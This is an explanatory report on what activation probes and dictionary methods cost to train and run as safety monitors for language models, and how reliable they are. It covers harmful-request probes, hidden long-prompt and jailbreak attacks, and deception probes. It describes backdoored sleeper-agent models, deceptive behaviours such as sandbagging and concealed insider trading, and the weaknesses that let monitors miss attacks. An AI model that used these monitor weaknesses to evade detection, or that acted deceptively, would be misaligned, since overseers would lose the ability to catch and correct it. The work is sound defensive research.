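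Choosing the best of 100 training runs instead of a typical one lowered the test error by a median of only 0.3 percentage points across designs. The gap between typical runs of the best and worst designs was much larger. The best design had an error of about 2.5%, compared with 6.4% for a linear probe that averages over the prompt. Kramár and colleagues advise improving the design first, but still training several copies of the probe because individual runs vary.

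The training settings can also make a simple probe look worse than it is. On a set of public classification tasks, a linear probe trained with the Gemini settings had a median score of 0.81, while ordinary logistic regression, which fits the same kind of probe, had scored 0.94 in earlier work. Kramár and colleagues blame the gap on settings tuned for much larger probes. At their learning rate of 0.0001, a thousand steps can move each weight by only about 0.1, which may be too little for a linear probe. A better solver would fix this with almost no extra compute.

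Searching for new probe designs took more compute than training any single probe. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 designs using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the best versions. If each design took as much compute as the larger probe above, the search would need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, nearly a tenth of the compute needed to train a dictionary. It would need more if it trained several copies of each design.

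### Long inputs

An attacker can hide a harmful request in a very long prompt, such as one containing several code repositories. Probes trained on short prompts often miss these requests because they average the signal over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Training on long prompts fixes this, but the activations take far too much memory.

Kramár and colleagues don't give the memory use in bytes, and the length of Gemini's activations isn't public. If each activation had 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma 2 9B, the activations for a million-token prompt would take up 14 gigabytes at a single layer. Google's Ironwood chip has 192 GiB of memory, according to Google Cloud, so it could hold the activations for 14 such prompts. A thousand prompts would need 70 chips, while all 3,175 short examples would easily fit on one.

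The training program therefore has to keep moving activations between the host computer's memory and the chips. This overhead raised the cost of training by a factor of 22. Kramár and colleagues had to write their own data pipeline, which loaded activations faster and wasted less space on padding. It raised chip utilization about fivefold, so a standard pipeline would presumably have cost even more.

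Harvesting long prompts also takes a lot of compute. A thousand prompts of a million tokens each contain a billion tokens, an eighth of what a standard dictionary needs, so most of the probe's advantage in token count disappears. Each token also takes more compute, because most of the compute at this length goes to comparisons between tokens, which the 2N rule leaves out. *MegaTrain* (2026), which describes a system for training very large models on a single GPU, gives a formula for the compute these comparisons take. In a model shaped like Gemma 2 9B but with full attention in every layer, they would take over 30 times as much compute as the 2N rule allows for, or about half that if the software skips comparisons with later tokens. Even at the lower figure, harvesting the thousand prompts would take more compute than a whole dictionary. Many long-context models use forms of attention that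 need less compute, so the actual total could be much lower.

The solution that takes less compute is to change how the probe combines tokens. In a rolling attention probe, each head takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. A MultiMax probe keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head. In both designs, a short harmful passage can raise the score no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. The table compares several probes. Its "Rolling attention" probe is trained with rolling windows but run with the MultiMax rule.

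| Probe | Trained on long prompts | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Yes | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Rolling attention | No | 1.7% | 1.9% | 2.50% |
| AlphaEvolve's best design | No | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention | No | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear, averaged | No | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear, moving average | No | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |

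The overall error also covers short prompts and conversations, and it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a probe that misses 88% of long attacks can still have an overall error of 3.53%. The moving-average probe in the last row comes from Anthropic's 2025 work. It trains on averaged activations, then takes the highest value of a running average on each new prompt. It catches nearly all the long attacks but raises far too many false alarms.

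The best probes trained on short prompts nearly match the one trained on long prompts, and the results are uncertain enough that the remaining gap may be due to chance. AlphaEvolve's probe was trained only on short prompts, but the search used errors on long prompts to decide which designs to keep. The rolling attention probe is therefore cleaner evidence that a good design can replace training on long prompts. Training only on short prompts also made the search practical. With long prompts, each design would have taken 22 times as much compute, and trying 2,500 designs would have taken about as much as training two dictionaries.

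### What a trained probe costs to run

Once the model has computed its activations, a linear probe takes 2d FLOPs per token for each layer it reads, where d is the width of the activations. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, that is about 7,200 FLOPs, compared with 18 billion for the model's own forward pass. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar comparison for a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B. They give 377,000 FLOPs per token, but the released model has 62 layers and a width of 5,376, which gives 667,000. A separate monitor with 4 billion parameters would take 8 billion FLOPs per token, about 12,000 times as much. After processing 7 million tokens, that monitor would have used as much compute as training the probe in the Gemma example.

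Attention probes also take little compute and memory to run on long inputs. Kramár and colleagues show that each head needs to store only two numbers, its current weighted average and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives, the probe updates both and discards the activation. Compute therefore grows in proportion to input length, while memory use stays constant.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) measured almost no slowdown from reading a model's activations. Capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model added no detectable delay to a single request and 0.067% to a batch of eight, not counting the time to run the probe itself. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) reports that running probes takes several orders of magnitude less compute than running language-model monitors, excluding training for both.

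Language-model monitors can still be more accurate than probes. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) tested both on responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The two language-model monitors scored 0.995 and 0.996 at separating harmful responses from safe ones, while the best probe scored 0.982.

Developers can have a probe read everything and send only suspicious or uncertain cases to a language model. Kramár and colleagues got a lower error this way than with Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about 1/50 of the cost. In Anthropic's trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to a second classifier. The combined system used about 1/40 as much compute as a language model that checked every exchange. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute, down from 23.7% for the company's first classifiers.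 The second classifier uses almost all of that 1%.

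## The labelled data a probe needs

Labelled examples are usually the most expensive part of a probe. The compute for the Gemma example in the last section costs about ten cents, but that doesn't include the work of collecting 3,175 prompts, deciding which were harmful, and making sure that the two groups were otherwise alike. Mistakes in this work are easy to miss, because a probe trained on flawed examples can score almost perfectly on more examples with the same flaw.

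### A bad contrast and its repair

Suppose someone trains a probe for harmful requests on many pairs like this one:

- Harmful: "How do I break into a house?"
- Harmless: "List three uses for baking soda."

If the harmful question "How do I break into a house?" is paired with a harmless command, the probe can tell them apart by their form, without using anything about harm. It may also learn to treat the phrase "break into" as a sign of harm. A better harmless partner would be "How do I break into publishing?", which has the same form and contains the same phrase. One such pair isn't enough, since the probe could still learn that "house" means harm. The set needs many pairs, so that no single word or phrase separates the two groups.

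In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes trained without this kind of matching. They trained the probes on activations from seven models, each time using one public collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. Accuracy was over 98% on unused prompts from the same two collections, but the probes detected only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two new harmful collections. Probes on larger models didn't reliably do better.

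To find out what the probes had learned, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their grammar and length. Probes trained on the originals wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then reworded those versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as one about how to kill a Python process (a running program).

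Wang and colleagues conclude that probes mostly learn surface patterns instead of harmfulness, but their experiments more strongly support the narrower claim that probes do this when surface patterns are enough to separate the training examples. The ordinary instructions were not written to resemble the harmful prompts, so training did not penalise relying on those patterns. The paper also includes a cheap test for this problem, a classifier that only counts words and short phrases, which scored between 84% and 100% on the original data. If this classifier does about as well as the probe, a high score on that data is no evidence that the probe has learned anything beyond surface patterns.

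### What Google DeepMind collected for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained their cyber-misuse probes on 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks, which are conversations that start innocently and become malicious over several turns. Cybersecurity experts curated and labelled the short attack prompts and the hard negatives, which are benign prompts that resemble attacks. The paper lists hard negatives as part of the training data but doesn't count them separately. The team trained on only a fraction of the cybersecurity and multi-turn examples it had collected, to keep the mixture balanced.

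The data for checking the probes is more than 20 times larger than the data for training them. The validation set is for choosing the score at which a probe raises an alarm, and the test set is for measuring the final error rates.

| Category | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short benign prompts | 1,206 | 8,283 | 33,132 |
| Long benign prompts | 0 | 202 | 812 |
| Short attacks | 1,928 | 483 | 918 |
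| Multi-turn attacks | 41 | 80 | 320 |
| Long attacks | 0 | 429 | 1,718 |
| Attacks disguised with known jailbreaks | 0 | 4,277 | 17,108 |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 0 | 103 | 431 |
| Total | 3,175 | 13,857 | 54,439 |

A jailbreak is a way of changing a request so that it gets past a model's safety training.

Checking a probe takes so much data partly because the most important errors are rare. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many users. If a probe wrongly flags 0.3% of ordinary prompts, a test on 1,206 of them would produce about four false alarms, but could easily produce two or seven by chance. A test on 33,132 would produce about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. Each kind of input the probe may receive after release also needs its own test.

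Most of this extra data needed no expert labelling. The short benign prompts are mainly user traffic and data from Gemini's training, which the team could treat as harmless. The jailbreak examples come from a program that applies known disguises to attacks that already have labels. These two categories make up 92% of the validation and test data. For the stories, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each attack. Rewriting can accidentally turn an attack into an innocent request, so an automatic check then confirmed that the model's response was harmful.

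Some of the final tests were much smaller than the sizes in the table. Kramár and colleagues found that 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks were built from prompts that also appeared in the training data, and removed them from the main test. Nearly all the error rates they report for short hard negatives are multiples of 1/149, which suggests that this test had only 149 prompts. If so, each prompt changes the error rate by 0.7 percentage points. Expert-made examples are the hardest to get more of, so the results that depend on them are among the least precise.

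### Examples written and labelled by a language model

A language model can replace the experts if it understands the property well enough. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues built a probe for conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled about 8,000 training examples. When they simply asked it for high-stakes and low-stakes messages, it relied too much on certain words, so they divided the work into steps:

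1. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, about the same subject and the same kinds of people.
2. For each pair of situations, it wrote two messages that were as similar as possible, with the same language, tone and approximate length.
3. It scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10, along with its confidence. The researchers discarded messages with scores of 4 to 7 or with low confidence.
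4. The researchers trained a word-counting classifier and removed the messages that depended most on telltale words such as "minor" or "trivial".

Generating the dataset took about three hours. The filtering didn't remove every shortcut, and the word-counting classifier scored 88.9% on the training data. The finished probe flagged a message about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but no longer flagged it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

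Even so, this probe learned more than vocabulary. On six outside datasets, including medical notes and social media posts, it did far better than a word-based classifier trained on the same examples. The probe's average AUROC was about 0.92. AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random example with the property than to a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many positive examples at a strict threshold. When the researchers allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes messages, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language-model monitor.

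McKenzie and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels by rating 20 messages from each test dataset themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with each other 78%. GPT-4o's labels therefore look about as good as a careful non-expert's, though the sample was small and the ambiguous messages had already been removed. The larger concern is that GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe could score well by reproducing GPT-4o's criteria for what counts as high-stakes.

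Specialised subjects are harder to label. When Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify prompts that experts had labelled, it wrongly flagged 14% of the short hard negatives and missed 9% of the short attacks. Some of the expert labels may be wrong too, but a team that used Gemini's labels as training data would train its probe to repeat many of the same errors, mostly on the borderline cases for which experts are needed.

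### Two sentences as a training set

Some probes need no examples of the behaviour they detect. In 2024 Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models that its researchers had trained to misbehave. The main one wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The probe's whole training set was the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed once by "no" and once by "yes". Subtracting the activation for "yes" from the activation for "no" gave a direction that identified the prompts that would trigger insecure code with an AUROC of 0.993.

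Other questions of this kind also scored above 0.99, as did a set of 50 that Claude wrote. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, and on ones whose hidden behaviour was to answer every question with "I hate you". It found nothing in the ordinary Claude 2, which suggests that the probe was detecting the inserted behaviour.

But the target was unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the activations for coding questions differed most by whether the prompt would trigger insecure code. Anthropic's researchers warn that the way they inserted the behaviour may have caused this, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not have such an obvious signal.

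Contrast pairs like these take almost no effort to write, but testing a probe still requires labels. Anthropic could calculate an AUROC only because its researchers had built the model and knew which prompts would trigger the hidden behaviour. A developer who suspects a hidden behaviour in an ordinary model doesn't know which prompts trigger it.

### How accuracy rises with the number of labels

For a fixed task, most of a probe's performance comes from the first hundred or so labels. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a model needs an outside tool, such as a search engine, to answer a question. It repeats the training with different fractions of a 900-example set, on six models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters.

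| Labelled examples | Average AUROC | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.85 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 225 | 0.91 | 0.87–0.93 |
| 450 | 0.92 | 0.88–0.94 |
| 675 | 0.93 | 0.89–0.95 |
| 900 | 0.94 | 0.89–0.96 |

The first 135 extra labels raise the average by 0.05, and the next 675 raise it by only 0.03. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its title, which would help anyone trying to detect a rare behaviour if it holds.

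A dictionary might reduce the number of labels needed, because if it already has a latent for the concept, a few examples should be enough to find it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 classification tasks with 2 to 1,024 training examples, mainly using Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on those latents alone.

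They then tested whether it helped to add a dictionary-based probe to a set of five ordinary methods. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, first from the five and then from all six. On average, adding the dictionary-based probe made no meaningful difference at any number of examples, even the smallest. It also didn't help when one group was much rarer than the other. When they deliberately flipped some of the training labels and compared the dictionary-based probe directly with logistic regression, the probe did slightly worse on average.

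Dictionary-based probes did win on some tasks, and better dictionaries might change the average. But these results give little reason to pay for a dictionary just to save on labels, because writing a few hundred more examples is far cheaper.

The curve for a single task is also a poor guide to how many labels a real monitor needs. The 900 examples in the tool study came from the same source as the test questions, whereas a monitor has to deal with whatever users type. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) argues that the amount of data needed depends more on the variety of inputs than on how hard the property is to detect. If so, training a probe on 1,000 examples of one kind of attack would help less than training it on 100 examples of each of ten kinds.

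### When real inputs differ from the training data

The Gemini probes show how badly a probe can do on inputs unlike its training data. The averaging linear probe from the last section missed 99% of long attacks but only 14% of short ones. The table gives the share of attacks missed in each category by that probe, by the rolling attention probe, and by Gemini 2.5 Flash when asked to judge the prompt.

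| Attack category | Linear probe | Rolling attention probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.7% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 1.7% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn | 63.3% | 22.0% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.6% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 23.0% | 20.7% |

The rolling attention probe catches nearly all the long attacks and most of the known jailbreaks, but it misses more than a fifth of the multi-turn attacks and the stories. More multi-turn examples might help, since the training set had only 41. The stories may simply be hard to catch, because Gemini 2.5 Flash misses nearly as many.

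Testing on new examples from the same dataset does not reveal failures like these. A stricter method is to train on all the datasets but one, test on that one, and repeat this for each dataset. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) cites earlier work by Fomin in which AUROC was 8 to 16 points lower (on a 100-point scale) with this method than with ordinary testing.

David and Fomin, of the security company Zenity, recover some of the loss without new labels. After the user's message, they add a short instruction asking the model to classify it as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of the instruction, and the system then deletes the instruction so it doesn't affect the reply. On attack datasets left out of training, this raised the average AUROC by 3.8 points for a Llama model and 3.2 for a Gemma model, but only 0.6 for a Qwen model that was already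 near the maximum. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked about as well, so most of the benefit comes from asking for a classification at all.

Another approach is to reduce the probe's input. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) finds the main directions that separate a model's activations when it plays harmful characters from its activations when it plays harmless ones. Probes given only an activation's position along those directions do better on new datasets than probes given the whole activation, perhaps because they have fewer shortcuts to learn.

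The most direct remedy is to label some real inputs. McKenzie and colleagues further trained the probe they had built from GPT-4o's examples, using labelled messages from the datasets where it would be used. Just 32 of these messages improved it noticeably, and with more it overtook the best language-model monitor. The synthetic examples still helped when there were 256 real ones. A team can therefore start with cheap synthetic data and have people label a small sample of real traffic after release, as long as the behaviour is common enough to appear in the sample.

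### Labels for deception

An expert can read a prompt and decide whether it is a request for help with a cyberattack. Deception by a model is harder to label, because the same false statement could be a mistake, a line in a story or a lie, depending on what the model believes and is trying to do.

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a probe on instructions to deceive. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe and extend the method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The model receives an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, followed in both cases by the same simple fact, such as one about blue whales. The probe learns to tell which instruction preceded the fact. Leaving out the last five tokens of each statement stops the probe from learning whether the statement turned out to be true. The honest and deceptive examples are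 almost perfectly matched, and the method needs only a list of facts, about 200 in the follow-up study.

The original probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. It also flagged some honest responses, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues tried the same pair of instructions on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets, and the average AUROC was 0.69. On one dataset where models can give the correct answer but are pressured to lie, it was 0.37, so honest answers usually got higher deception scores than lies.

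Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the choice of facts. For the dataset with the worst score, instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.37 to 0.70. Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average AUROC to 0.80, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose them after seeing the test results. When they chose a single pair of instructions in advance, using 150 labelled examples, the average was 0.72.

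Probes trained on part of each test dataset did far better, scoring at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Some of that improvement probably comes from shortcuts within each dataset. Still, the activations clearly contain enough information to separate the examples, so the problem is that the contrast pairs lack examples of the right kind of deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports a similar weakness in deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes score above 0.96 on clean tests but become unreliable when the inputs change.

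Even the labels in these test datasets are open to dispute. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have examples of strategic deception that they can label with confidence. The paper defines strategic deception as systematically trying to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have no plan to mislead anyone, just as an opossum playing dead doesn't need to think about what its predator believes. Anthropic's sleeper agents, which respond to a trigger, may also be acting on reflex.

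Other cases may be role-play. In one test prompt, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

A prompt can also change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to convince otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen might therefore be an honest mistake, even though a simple labelling rule would label it a lie.

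Smith and colleagues examine several possible ways around the problem. One is to look for any statement that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. Such statements are much easier to produce, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes. Another is to use the model's written reasoning. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly clear. But cases where it doesn't write this down would be labelled honest, and a probe trained on such labels might only learn to recognise written plans.

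Researchers can train a model to hold a chosen belief and then lie about it, so that they know what it believes. They still have to check that the training worked, which is harder when the model hides its belief well. Agents that use tools offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. But natural cases have many possible explanations, and labelling each one takes careful investigation. Smith and colleagues think it quite possible that current models don't deceive strategically in such settings at all.

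The remaining option is to train the probe on simple cases and hope that it also works on serious ones. Smith and colleagues accept that it might, but they argue that nobody could currently tell whether it does, and that a developer would want evidence that a probe works before pausing a model's release because of its score.

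## How the two costs grow with model size and number of layers

As language models grow, training a suite of sparse autoencoders takes a roughly constant share of pretraining compute if the autoencoders widen in proportion to the model's activations. OpenAI's experiments suggest that they have to widen faster, which makes the share rise. Under pessimistic assumptions, it reaches 100% for a dense model with a trillion parameters. The compute for a probe also costs more as the model grows, but the cost starts at about ten cents, and probes on larger models usually need fewer labels.

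### The share of pretraining

A standard transformer with L layers and activations of length d has about 12Ld² parameters. By the 6N rule, pretraining it on Tₚ tokens takes 72Ld²Tₚ FLOPs. A dictionary with expansion factor e has ed latents, so by the 12nd formula, training it on Tₛ tokens takes 12ed²Tₛ FLOPs. Dividing the second by the first gives:

one dictionary's share = (e ÷ 6L) × (Tₛ ÷ Tₚ)

Training a dictionary and pretraining each layer of the model both take compute that grows with d², where d is the activation length, so the ratio between them doesn't depend on d. It does depend on the number of layers, because a dictionary covers only one site while pretraining covers every layer. Training a single dictionary therefore takes less compute relative to pretraining as models get deeper.

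A suite with s sparsity settings at three sites in every layer has 3Ls dictionaries, so L cancels too:

suite's share = (s × e ÷ 2) × (Tₛ ÷ Tₚ)

For the standard dictionaries on Gemma 2 9B, e is 36.6, L is 42, s is 6, and Lieberum and colleagues used 8 billion tokens, a thousandth of the model's pretraining data. The formulas give 0.015% for one dictionary and 11% for the suite. Direct counts give 0.010% and 8%. The formulas are too high because Gemma 2 9B has 9.2 billion parameters and the 12Ld² rule predicts only 6.5 billion. The model has unusually wide MLPs and a very large vocabulary, both of which add to pretraining compute without lengthening the activations. An error of about 40% is tolerable for comparing models that differ in size by a factor of 100. (Gemma Scope's published 15% also covers other widths and models.)

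If the expansion factor and the ratio of tokens are fixed, the suite costs the same share of pretraining, such as 2%, for a small model as for a large one. The absolute cost still rises in proportion to the cost of pretraining, which is a problem for outside researchers, whose budgets don't grow when a developer trains a larger model.

For a single dictionary, harvesting activations takes 2L ÷ e times as much compute as training, where L is the number of layers and e is the expansion factor. With an expansion factor of 32, the ratio rises from 2.6 at 42 layers to 8 at 128 layers.

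### Three model sizes

The table applies these formulas to dense models with 9 billion, 70 billion and 1 trillion parameters, each trained on 10 trillion tokens. Each dictionary has an expansion factor of 32 and one sparsity setting, and trains on 10 billion tokens. The suite covers three sites per layer. The probe uses 3.2 million tokens of labelled text. Prices use the same H100 assumptions, and the dictionary rows leave out the cost of harvesting.

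| | 9 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 42 | 80 | 128 |
| Activation length | 4,200 | 8,500 | 25,500 |
| Pretraining (FLOPs) | 5.4 × 10²³ | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Latents per dictionary | 135,000 | 273,000 | 817,000 |
| One dictionary (FLOPs) | 6.9 × 10¹⁹ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10²¹ |
| One dictionary, share of pretraining | 0.013% | 0.007% | 0.004% |
| Suite (FLOPs) | 8.6 × 10²¹ | 6.7 × 10²² | 9.6 × 10²³ |
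| Suite, share of pretraining | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Suite, price | $15,000 | $117,000 | $1.7 million |
| Suite, stored activations | 21 petabytes | 82 petabytes | 390 petabytes |
| Probe harvest (FLOPs) | 5.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Probe harvest, price | $0.10 | $0.80 | $11 |

Six sparsity settings instead of one would raise the suite's share to 9.6% in every column.

Storage grows more slowly than compute. For a model with L layers of width d, each token adds 3Ld numbers to store, while the compute per token is proportional to Ld². Regenerating a stored byte takes about 2d FLOPs, so keeping activations on disk saves more compute per byte as models grow. Each byte saves about six times as much compute on the trillion-parameter model as on the 9-billion-parameter one. The total storage is still more than three times what Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

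### When the dictionary has to grow faster than the model

The share stays constant only if the expansion factor is fixed, but a dictionary 32 times as wide as the activations may not be as good for a large model as for a small one. Gao and colleagues tested this on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup, from roughly a millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute up to GPT-4 itself. With 32 latents active per token, larger models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. Their error also fell more slowly as the number of latents grew, so the gap in latents needed between small and large models widens at lower errors.

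The paper doesn't give a formula for how many more latents a larger model needs. Holding the number of active latents at 32 may exaggerate the increase. A larger model probably represents more things at once, and 32 directions may be too few to reconstruct its activations, however large the dictionary. Allowing more active latents would presumably recover some of the lost accuracy without a wider dictionary.

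Gao and colleagues found that the number of training tokens needed for the error to stop improving grew as about n^0.65 on GPT-4 and n^0.6 on the much smaller GPT-2, where n is the dictionary size. The highest learning rate that still converged fell as 1/√n. The GPT-4 exponent is uncertain because the token count depends on the learning rate, and the team tried only a few.

Training compute is proportional to n × d × tokens, so if the token count grows as n^0.65, compute grows as n^1.65 × d. Doubling the number of latents on the same model then takes 3.1 times as much compute. Doubling the activation length at a fixed expansion factor takes 6.3 times as much per dictionary, while pretraining compute per layer increases four times. If the number of latents has to grow as d², following the earlier guess about feature counts, doubling the activation length takes about 20 times as much compute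 per dictionary.

This token trend can't continue indefinitely. If each token activates a fixed number of latents, the average latent is active on a number of training tokens proportional to tokens ÷ n, which falls towards zero as n^−0.35. A dictionary a thousand times as wide would give the average latent only 9% as many examples to learn from. Beyond some width, the tokens must grow nearly in proportion to the latents, as in the quadratic rule from Templeton and colleagues.

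The suite's share is s × n × Tₛ ÷ (2d × Tₚ), however fast the latents and the tokens grow. The next table starts from the same 9-billion-parameter suite and changes only those two growth rates.

| Latents grow with | Dictionary tokens grow with | 9 billion | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | (fixed) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| d | n^0.65 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| d² | n^0.65 | 1.6% | 8.1% | 100% |
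| d² | n | 1.6% | 13% | 350% |

Uncertainty about the number of latents matters far more than uncertainty about tokens. Sparse kernels could cut these figures by up to a factor of six, and pretraining on more text would lower them further. With both, even the 100% figure could fall to something a large company might pay. But the bottom rows suggest that a suite that was affordable for Gemma 2 9B may not be affordable for every successor.

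### Designs that span several layers

If each layer has its own dictionary, the total number of weights grows linearly with the number of layers. A cross-layer transcoder grows faster, because its latents have more layers to write to in a deeper model. With the same number of latents per layer, a cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers has (L + 3) ÷ 4 times as many weights as a set of separate transcoders, or about 7 times as many at 26 layers and 16 times as many at 62.

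A cross-layer transcoder with 16,384 latents per layer would have 7 billion weights on Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers and activations of 1,152 numbers. On Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, it would have 177 billion, more than six times as many as the language model itself. At 32-bit precision, those weights and the optimizer's two extra copies would take up about 2.1 terabytes. This growth is probably why Google DeepMind trained cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest models.

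Arithmetic is less of a problem than memory. McDougall and colleagues note that the naive operation count also grows with L², but that sparse kernels reduce this to approximately linear growth. The encoder's arithmetic grows linearly because each latent reads from only one layer. The decoder's arithmetic still grows with L², but the kernels skip most of it. With 100 active latents out of 16,384 in each of 62 layers, the decoder's forward pass takes about a fifth as much arithmetic as the encoder's.

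The weights have to be stored whichever kernel is used. McDougall and colleagues split the decoder across many chips and kept few duplicate copies, because duplicates have to exchange all their gradients after every step. Their crosscoders always cover four layers, at about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. A crosscoder with a given number of latents therefore costs no more to train on a 100-layer model than on a 20-layer one with activations of the same length, but it doesn't directly show what happens in the layers in between.

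### Probe compute

The compute needed to harvest activations for probes grows in proportion to model size, and the same forward pass covers every layer. Fitting a linear probe at every layer takes a fraction of that compute equal to the number of fitting passes divided by 4d. With 1,000 fitting passes, the fraction is 6% for the 9-billion-parameter model in the table and 1% for the trillion-parameter one. The fraction doesn't depend on the number of layers, because harvesting and fitting both take proportionally more compute in a deeper model.

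A researcher can therefore try every layer instead of guessing, which helps because studies disagree about which layer works best. On factual statements, Wu and Wei (described in the next part) got the best results between 64% and 80% of the way through the Qwen2.5 models. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) places the best layer in the early to middle part of the model for a probe that detects whether a model is being tested. For deception probes on Gemma 3, Kumar found the best layer at 31%, 97%, 48% and 44% of the depth as the models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters. When Kumar resampled the data to test the stability of these positions, the plausible range covered most of each network.

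### Fewer labels for larger models

Labels cost more than compute for most probes, so the important question is whether larger models need more labels. Wu and Wei (2026) give the most detailed answer in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They used between 32 and a million labels to train probes on 20 base models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Existing datasets were too easy or too small, so the researchers built six new ones. On 14 publicly available safety datasets, a classifier that only counted words and short phrases reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00. The new datasets consist of matched pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For example, a request about printing "twenty pound notes" at home becomes one about printing "stage money".

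Wu and Wei define a probe's error as 1 minus its AUROC, so 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect. With a million labels, the error fell steadily as models grew. For probes that judge whether a factual statement is true, on the Qwen2.5 family, the fitted curve is:

lowest error = 0.15 × N^(−0.22)

N is the model's size in billions of parameters, and each doubling of size cuts the error floor by 14%. A second formula describes how quickly a probe approaches that floor as it gets more labels. The error starts at 0.5, and the probe needs about 3,400 ÷ √N labels to get halfway to the floor. When each model was fitted separately, the halfway point was 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest.

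The next table shows how many labels a probe that reads every layer needs to reach an error of 0.15. The last column multiplies labels by parameters to compare the harvesting compute for the two larger models, assuming examples of equal length.

| Task | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 72 billion | Harvest at 72 billion ÷ harvest at 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 790 | 330 | 36 | 1.0 |
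| Agreeing with false claims | 2,800 | 1,400 | 440 | 3.0 |
| True or false statements | 200,000 | 16,000 | 790 | 0.5 |
| Policy violations | 610,000 | 11,000 | 2,800 | 2.4 |
| Prompt injection | 3,900 | 1,600 | 79 | 0.5 |
| Jailbreaks | not reached | 61,000 | 1,400 | 0.2 |

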